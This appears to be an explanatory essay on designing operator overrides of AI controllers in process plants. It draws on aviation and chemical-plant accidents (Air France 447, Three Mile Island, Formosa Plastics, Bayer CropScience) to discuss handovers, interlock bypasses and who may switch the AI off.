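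Within the AI group, however, participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions tended to score higher on awareness, as did those who found the AI easier to understand, so the data don't simply show that obedience reduces awareness. Abbas and colleagues tested many correlations, and neither of these was among the few that passed their strictest statistical test. The trust scores are just as hard to interpret. Perhaps out of regret, one participant who followed the written procedures and failed gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had relied on it.

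The largest gap for override design is that Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggestions as always optimal, so their experiments can't show whether people would notice a wrong one or how they would manage if the AI stopped. A 2008 study by Elin Bahner and her colleagues comes closer to answering these questions. In it, 24 people ran a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. Participants checked too little of its advice, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least.

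Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 examine operators supervising learned controllers. The recent Torino papers analyse the same kind of advisory system, again mainly with students. Learned controllers have moved the valves on real columns since 2022, but no published experiment seems to have had experienced plant operators supervise one that then failed.

Accounts from plants give only a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. In PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, one engineer recalls that the operators of a urea reactor often did not understand the control actions of a 1990s expert system. The site relied on ordinary alarms, written responses and a lead operator who supervised the system as he would a person.

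### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the aircraft from stalling.

The captain was resting. The two copilots had no training in flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speeds. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The speed readings had been false for less than a minute. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

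The displays probably added to the confusion. The flight director, which shows pilots where to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes indicated a climb. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. At one point a copilot correctly lowered the nose, and the warning came back.

This is a hard case because disconnecting was reasonable. An autopilot can't fly safely on false speeds, however reliable it is, so a handover was necessary. The accident shows what happens when automation disconnects without warning, in the middle of a disturbance, and changes the remaining controls at the same moment. It doesn't show that automation had eroded the crew's skill, since the French investigators found that they had never received the relevant training.

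This could easily happen in a plant. Suppose the column's feed flow meter fails during an upset. The AI detects impossible data and disengages, several control loops change mode, and a dozen alarms sound. The operator has been out of the loop for hours and now has to control the column with one reading missing.

The accident suggests several design rules for that moment. If the process can tolerate it, the DCS should hold the valves at known, moderate positions for a few minutes, much as the airline's procedure called for a set pitch and thrust. The first line on the screen should name the failed sensor and the loops that changed mode. The AI's recommendations should stay off the display until someone asks for them. An alarm should never clear because its measurement has become invalid.

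### When a controller hides a growing fault

A controller that keeps running too long can be just as dangerous as one that disengages early, as Air France 447's autopilot did. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that operators don't see the trend until it is beyond control.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in an outer engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by applying more and more opposite control while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

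The same thing can happen in a plant over weeks. Suppose an AI holds the exothermic reactor at 80 °C with the cooling valve 40% open, and dirt begins to build up in the cooling jacket. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening and the dirt has removed a fraction *f* of it, the valve has to open to

$$v = \frac{40\%}{1-f}$$

With a loss of two percentage points a day, the month looks like this:

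| Day | Cooling lost | Valve opening | Temperature | Extra heat the cooling could still remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 80 °C | 150% |
| 15 | 30% | 57% | 80 °C | 75% |
| 25 | 50% | 80% | 80 °C | 25% |
| 30 | 60% | 100% | 80 °C | None |

For a month, the operator sees the temperature stay at its setpoint. The valve moves 17 points in the first 15 days and 20 in the last five, so even an operator who checks it weekly may misjudge how quickly its remaining travel is shrinking. On day 31, the temperature starts to rise, and the AI can't correct it because the valve has no travel left.

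Taking over shortly before then is also risky. On day 28 the reactor needs the valve 91% open. An operator who switches to manual and types in the usual 40% supplies less than half the cooling required. A bumpless transfer avoids that mistake, but the fallback controller can open the valve only 9 percentage points further.

A PID controller would hide this fault too, but it compensates with one valve, which an operator can learn to watch. An AI that coordinates many variables might trim the feed, cool the incoming material and open the valve a little, so that no single value looks odd.

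### Remedies and their evidence

The most obvious remedy is to show operators what the AI is about to do. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that made automation's activity visible. The displays helped with automation of individual components, but a third experiment, with automation that took over steps in a procedure, did not reproduce the benefit. The value of transparency is therefore uncertain for agents like Honeywell's that work through procedures. A presentation hosted by NASA, however, argues that transparency can reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits of automation.

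A trained controller's future moves are also harder to show than MPC's, because a trained policy usually produces only the current move. To display the next half-hour, engineers have to run the policy against a simulated plant, and the forecast will mislead operators wherever the simulation is wrong. A short reason, such as "warmer feed expected in 10 minutes", might prevent more surprises than a detailed curve, provided the software derives it from the controller's actual inputs.

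Showing the remaining margin is simpler. The DCS can calculate the last column of the reactor table from the valve position and the heat load, without the AI. Nobody seems to have tested such a display with operators of AI-run plants, but it costs little and reveals a fault that does not show in the temperature, so a site has little reason to wait for a trial.

Research on mode displays shows more clearly what fails than what works. The eye-tracking study is strong evidence against small labels. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Sarter found that pilots detected unexpected mode changes faster and more reliably when a wristband vibrated. A control room could get a similar effect from a distinct sound and a change in the colour of the whole loop display. The signal should be strongest for changes that no person commanded.

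An early warning would address the sudden handover that was the worst feature of Air France 447, but only for faults that develop gradually. On the reactor, an alarm at 80% valve opening gives the operator five days' notice, while one at 100% gives almost none. If the AI's server crashes, there is no time for a warning, and the fallback controller has to run the reactor while the operator works out what has happened.

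Software might also warn that the operator is about to fail. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on process data, alarms and participants' actions, and reported 95.8% accuracy in predicting who would fail in the cooling emergency. The result comes from one scenario and a few dozen students. The warning would be better sent to a shift supervisor, since an overloaded operator may not welcome another alarm.

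Of the measures against complacency, training has the most direct evidence. In Bahner's experiment, participants who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice significantly more than the others. It is unknown whether the effect lasts for years. The failures belong in a simulator, because operators who saw deliberate failures in the real plant would stop trusting the AI, as Bainbridge also warned.

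Regularly running the process without the AI is the only remedy that lets operators practise on the real process, but direct evidence from plants is missing. Casner's results suggest that the practice should include diagnosis. For example, an instructor could hide one reading and ask the operator to work out its value from the others. With four crews on 12-hour shifts, one day a month without the AI gives each crew a turn about every two months. If three people on each crew take turns at the column, each runs it without the AI only twice a year.

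## When the operator's override is the dangerous act

Practice makes operators better at taking over, but it doesn't tell them when they should. Much of the writing on AI takes the answer for granted and holds that a human should always have the last word. The argument needs four premises:

1. The person knows more about the situation than the machine does.
2. The person has time to judge it.
3. The person means well.
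4. The person answers for the result and will therefore take care.

If all four hold, letting the machine prevail would replace a better decision with a worse one. But an operator in a process plant can override two different machines, the controller and the protective system. In each of the accidents below, people overrode the protective system. None involved AI, so they are evidence about people's judgement, not about the quality of any AI controller.

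### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the circuit that cooled the reactor, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

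Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. A few minutes later an operator switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100.

The operators saw that the water level was high and rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit under pressure. Their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. A light on the panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms were sounding. The level was rising because water was boiling in the reactor and the steam was pushing water up into the tank, even though the circuit was emptying.

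About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have replaced that at full flow, but not at a tenth of full flow. Investigators concluded that the reactor core would have avoided damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The radiation released had a negligible effect on people's physical health, but the accident cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion.

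The operators had far more information than the logic that started the pumps, so the first premise was true in one sense. But the simple rule did better because it acted on the falling pressure, a true sign of the leak. Extra information is useful only to someone who has the right explanation for it. Thirteen months earlier, after a similar incident at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling. The warning led to no new instructions, which is one reason the investigators did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

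Fairly cheap changes would have helped. A sensor on the relief valve could have shown its real position. The control room displayed temperature and pressure separately, and a display that combined them could have shown that the water was boiling.

### Formosa Plastics, 2004

Formosa Plastics' plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator who had been washing out a reactor went to the floor below to drain it. Because the operator died, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) used the positions of valves and hoses to work out what probably happened next. CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) says the operator went to the wrong reactor, which was in the same position in another group of four and was in the middle of a batch.

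The reactor's bottom valve would not open because an interlock held it shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 psi, and the pressure was about 70 psi. An operator who believed the reactor contained only wash water would naturally have blamed a faulty valve. The plant kept an emergency air hose that could open the valve directly, and the operator connected it. About 7 tonnes of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded within five minutes, killing five people.

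The hose was there so that operators could open the valve under pressure, which the interlock otherwise prevented. If a reaction ran away, they could then connect the reactor to an empty one and avoid venting vinyl chloride to the atmosphere.

Draining a clean reactor was not urgent, so the operator had time to judge, but nothing prompted a doubt. The panel showed the reactor's number and the positions of its valves. The pressure reading was upstairs, and operators did not normally carry radios. The procedure required a supervisor to authorise the bypass but not to be present, and the company had eliminated the group leaders who used to be nearby.

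A hazard review in 1992 had identified the danger and recommended that the bypass require a supervisor's key, but nobody made the change. About 60 days before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission on a running reactor. Managers set a deadline of 1 April for a new design and met several times, but they could not agree on the design.

A pressure reading beside the valve would probably have stopped the operator. Requiring a second person's approval is less reliable. Formosa's plant in Delaware City fitted two locks to each bottom valve and gave one key to the cleaning operator and one to the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks. The control room operator's approval added no information about the reactor's state, so for routine draining, a lock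 that releases its key only when the reactor's pressure is low would be better.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide methomyl. A vessel called the residue treater heated waste solvent to about 135 °C to destroy the methomyl left in it. At that temperature methomyl breaks down as fast as it arrives and the released heat stays manageable, but in a cold vessel methomyl accumulates. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough and its contents were circulating.

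*Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (CSB, 2011) reports that the vessel's heater was too weak, reaching only about 130 °C according to operators. Some of them had become accustomed to bypassing the temperature interlock when the vessel was 5 to 10 degrees short of the required temperature and letting the reaction supply the remaining heat. The interlock needed a password, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome functions during start-up. CSB chairman John Bresland testified that managers and engineers had long known about the practice.

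On 28 August 2008, during a difficult restart with a new control system, the operators began feeding the nearly empty vessel at 4 a.m. Nobody had filled it with hot solvent first, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. That evening the contents were at 60 to 65 °C. The CSB estimated that the methomyl concentration eventually reached at least 40%, in a vessel whose cooler could handle an average of about 0.5%. When the temperature started to climb, the operator in the control room thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat came from the reaction. The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., and the vessel exploded eight minutes later.

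The operators meant well and were trying to start a plant with a known defect, using a method that had worked before. The fourth premise held up less well, because the people who bypass a safeguard are often not the ones near it. The two people who died were outside operators whom the control room had sent to look for a blocked vent.

The best remedy was a stronger heater. Failing that, engineers could have studied whether feeding at 125 °C was safe and, if so, lowered the interlock's setting for start-ups. That would have allowed the operators' usual practice and still blocked the feed at 65 °C. People often need relief from only a small part of an interlock's protection, but a bypass removes all of it.

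Bayer's hazard review had assumed that the interlocks would be active throughout. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records the agency's later recommendation that such reviews specifically examine the intentional bypassing of safeguards. CSB (2022) also lists disabled interlocks among the safety issues in its report on an accident at a Kuraray America plant.

### Authority over the AI and authority over protection

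These accidents suggest that an operator's authority should depend on which machine the operator is overruling and in which direction, but they are a poor argument against an "AI off" button.

| Act | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Override the AI or revert to the fallback | The operator on duty, alone | None |
| Start a trip or an emergency shutdown | The operator on duty, alone | None |
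| Stop a protective action that has started | The operator, with a supervisor if time allows | Continuing would itself be dangerous, and a second measurement confirms it |
| Bypass a protective function in advance | An authorised person | A permit, a time limit and substitute protection |

An AI controller may also provide protection, such as the early steam shutoff at 4.6 bar described earlier. If "AI off" also disables that shutoff, the operator has bypassed a safeguard without meaning to. Either the shutoff should keep running separately from the AI, or the safety analysis should not count it as protection.

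The operator's own commands also need some checking after a reversion. If the guard checks only the AI's commands, an operator can enter a steam flow that the guard would have blocked had the AI sent it. For manual entries, a warning is probably better than a block, because the error may be in the guard's model. The clamps that protect equipment should apply to all commands, whether they come from the AI or an operator.

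### Letting a protective action finish

IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems in nuclear power plants, requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has started, whether automatically or by hand. Only a separate, deliberate act may return the equipment to normal. NRC's *Codes and Standards* (1998) made the standard's 1991 edition mandatory for new US nuclear plants and voluntary for existing ones.

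Suppose the pressure in the column reaches 5 bar, the SIS starts to close the steam shutoff valve, and the pressure falls to 4.9 bar when the valve is half closed. The rule makes the valve close fully and stay closed until somebody resets the trip. Otherwise, the valve might reopen and the pressure climb back to the limit repeatedly.

Resetting the column's trip should allow an operator to open the steam valve, but the valve should not open by itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC asked all operating plants to check their drawings to see what safety equipment does when someone resets the signal that started it.

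The standard leaves room for deliberate intervention, although people often take the completion rule to mean that operators can't interfere. The idea behind the rule also predates the Three Mile Island accident, which it seems to address. NRC (1999) quotes a 1971 standard, IEEE 279, that already included "completion of the protective action" in its definition of a protective function. In the accident, the pumps started fully, and an operator then deliberately cut them back.

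So the NRC had to regulate the decision to override as well as the equipment. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, told plants to check their procedures and training so that operators would not override automatic safety actions. One early NRC bulletin still allowed overrides after "careful review of plant conditions". *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A* (1979) replaced this with a stricter test that allowed operators to override only if letting the safety system continue would make the plant unsafe. It also barred them from basing a decision on a single reading when other readings could confirm it.

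The Three Mile Island crew could have believed they met the looser test, and might even have argued that a completely full system was unsafe. They would have found the confirmation requirement harder to meet, because the rising level suggested too much water and the falling pressure suggested too little. A chemical plant could adopt both conditions in its own procedures almost word for word.

### How plants control a bypass

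Process plants need bypasses because technicians have to test sensors and some trips would prevent a start-up, so plants control how bypasses are used. CSB cites industry guidance that calls for a formal policy, a check that the bypass method is appropriate, a time limit, monitoring of the process during the bypass, and notice to everybody affected. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants required a manager's signature on a written permit, alternative safeguards, and a new evaluation every 24 hours.

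For a test of the column's pressure sensor, the controls might work like this:

- A permit names the function, the reason and the person responsible, and expires after two hours.
- A key switch disables that one function. The site has a single key for the whole unit, so nobody can disable two functions at once.
- The control room display shows the bypass for as long as it lasts, and an alarm sounds when the time is up.
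- An operator watches a second pressure gauge, with the shutdown button within reach.
- The AI is out of control of the column, or confined to a narrow range well below the trip.

The last item is easy to forget. An AI that normally works near a limit cannot allow for the missing trip unless engineers have given it that information.

The time limit on bypasses matters because even short ones can make a trip much less reliable. The column's pressure trip had an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0088. If technicians bypass it for eight hours a month, it is out of service for 96 of the year's 8,760 hours, which adds 0.011. The total is about 0.02, so the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and more than half of its unavailability comes from the bypass. The effect is worse if the bypass coincides with start-ups, when upsets are more common.

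A visible indication of an override matters for the same reason. NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes two events in which people had overridden the signals that would close a reactor building's ventilation valves during an accident. The operators did not know that automatic closure was out of service, and the control room had no continuous indication of it.

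AI agents that carry out procedures add a new risk because start-up procedures often contain legitimate bypass steps. An agent should stop at each one and wait for a person with a key. An AI that learned start-ups from operating records would be riskier still, because at a plant like Bayer's it would learn that feeding the vessel early is normal.

### The case for the operator

Protective systems are also sometimes wrong, and defenders of operators' authority have good examples. A failed sensor can shut down a healthy plant. The shutdown is itself a disturbance, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater. In its guidance on protection against overfilling a reactor vessel, the NRC accordingly asks designers to minimise inadvertent trips of the feedwater system.

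Suppose the column's trip relies on one pressure sensor, which causes 0.3 false trips a year, while genuine demands occur 0.1 times a year. Three trips in four are then false, and an operator who doubts a trip will usually be right. Whether to cancel it is another matter. If a shutdown costs $200,000 and a burst column $100 million, cancelling pays only if the probability *p* that the trip is genuine satisfies

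$$p \times 100 < (1-p) \times 0.2$$

in millions of dollars, or *p* below about 0.2%. This assumes that nothing else protects the column. If the relief valve would prevent 99 bursts in 100, the threshold rises to about 17%, still below the 25% chance that the trip is genuine.

A second gauge that reads a normal 4 bar could bring the probability under the threshold. But if that gauge is reliable enough to justify cancelling a trip, engineers should connect it to the trip system. Requiring two of three sensors to agree before a trip prevents most false trips without an operator having to risk cancelling a real one.

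Unforeseen situations are a stronger argument for allowing overrides, because better sensors don't solve them. A false fire signal might cause a trip that isolates a reactor's cooling water, which somebody then has to restore. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that US nuclear plant staff may depart from their licence in an emergency, but at least a licensed senior operator has to approve. A sensible model for a chemical plant would likewise let a person overrule nearly anything, with stricter requirements for overrides that remove more protection.

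In the thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, Wen (2023) models the risk from such disagreements on a simulated oil and gas separator and a stirred reactor, and lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage among the causes. Wen separates conflicts over what the two sides observe, how they interpret it and what they do, which is useful because each needs a different remedy. At Three Mile Island people misinterpreted true readings, so more sensors of the same kind would not have helped much. At Illiopolis the interlock had the right reactor's pressure and the operator had no reading at all. Wen concludes that conflict raises risk faster and more severely than faults alone tend to, but a simulation can't show how often real operators and controllers disagree, or which of them is usually right.

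### Removing an AI that was right

Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, but their doubts seem to have been unfounded, since the trial succeeded without a manual takeover. If they had stopped it, the column would have gone through several handovers unnecessarily.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI really is at fault, *L* the expected loss if a faulty AI stays in control, and *R* the expected cost of reverting. Reverting is worthwhile if

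$$p > \frac{R}{L}$$

Suppose a handover costs $5,000 in poor product and a trip of the column costs $100,000. If a faulty AI would cause a trip, *L* is $100,000. The fallback may also be unfit and cause the trip itself. By the earlier estimate, a fallback tested monthly is unfit about 2% of the time, so *R* is $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000, and the operator should revert if the probability that the AI is faulty is above 7%. With yearly tests the fallback is unfit 21% of the time, which raises the threshold to 26%, so the operator needs stronger evidence of a fault before reverting.

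On an exothermic reactor, where *L* might be $10 million, the threshold falls to about 0.3% even with the neglected fallback. The operator should therefore act on even a slight suspicion, but should start the trip rather than switch to the fallback if the fallback may not be able to hold the reactor.

Frequent reversions can also make a plant less safe. If operators revert 50 times a year and one handover in a hundred leads to a genuine demand on the pressure trip, reversions add 0.5 demands a year to the original 0.1. The expected interval between overpressure accidents then falls from about 1,140 years to about 190. These inputs are invented. Nobody seems to have published counts of needless reversions, so each site would have to collect its own.

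It is better to add a milder option beside the override button than to make the button harder to use. For example, a "hold" button could freeze the AI's output for five minutes while the operator checks the feed temperature. That would suit a slow column, but not the reactor, where the frozen value may itself be dangerous. Engineers should also review every reversion and tell the operators what they found, without blame. If every reversion in a year turns out to have been necessary, operators are probably waiting too long to revert.

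### Who may press "AI off"

Bayer's passwords interfered with the work, so a control meant for a few people was open to everyone in the room. A password on "AI off" would probably also fail to restrict access, or else it would delay the operator in an emergency.

Restricting access by location is faster than requiring a password. The button should work only from the consoles of the unit it affects, for whoever is on duty there, so that the locked control room door replaces the password. A manager in an office or a vendor's engineer with a remote connection should have to phone the operator. This also limits what an intruder can do, because someone who could revert every AI on a site at once could overload the night shift without controlling any valves directly. The DCS should therefore refuse reversion commands from the business network, but still allow automatic reversions by the watchdog.

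A field operator who hears a pump vibrating should also be able to have the AI removed from control. A radio call is enough if the site has agreed that the control room will remove the AI before asking why. If there is real danger, the field operator can press the shutdown button.

An operator might still misuse the override by switching the AI off every night out of dislike, or to make it look bad during a trial. The DCS can record the time, the console and the state of the column at each press, and prompt the operator for a reason once the column is steady. A supervisor who sees a pattern can wait until the next day to discuss it with the operator.

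Restoring the AI to control should require a named login and the agreement of a second person, who should check something the first has not, such as the laboratory result or the valve in the field. No manager should be able to restore it over the objection of the console operator, who would have to deal with the consequences.
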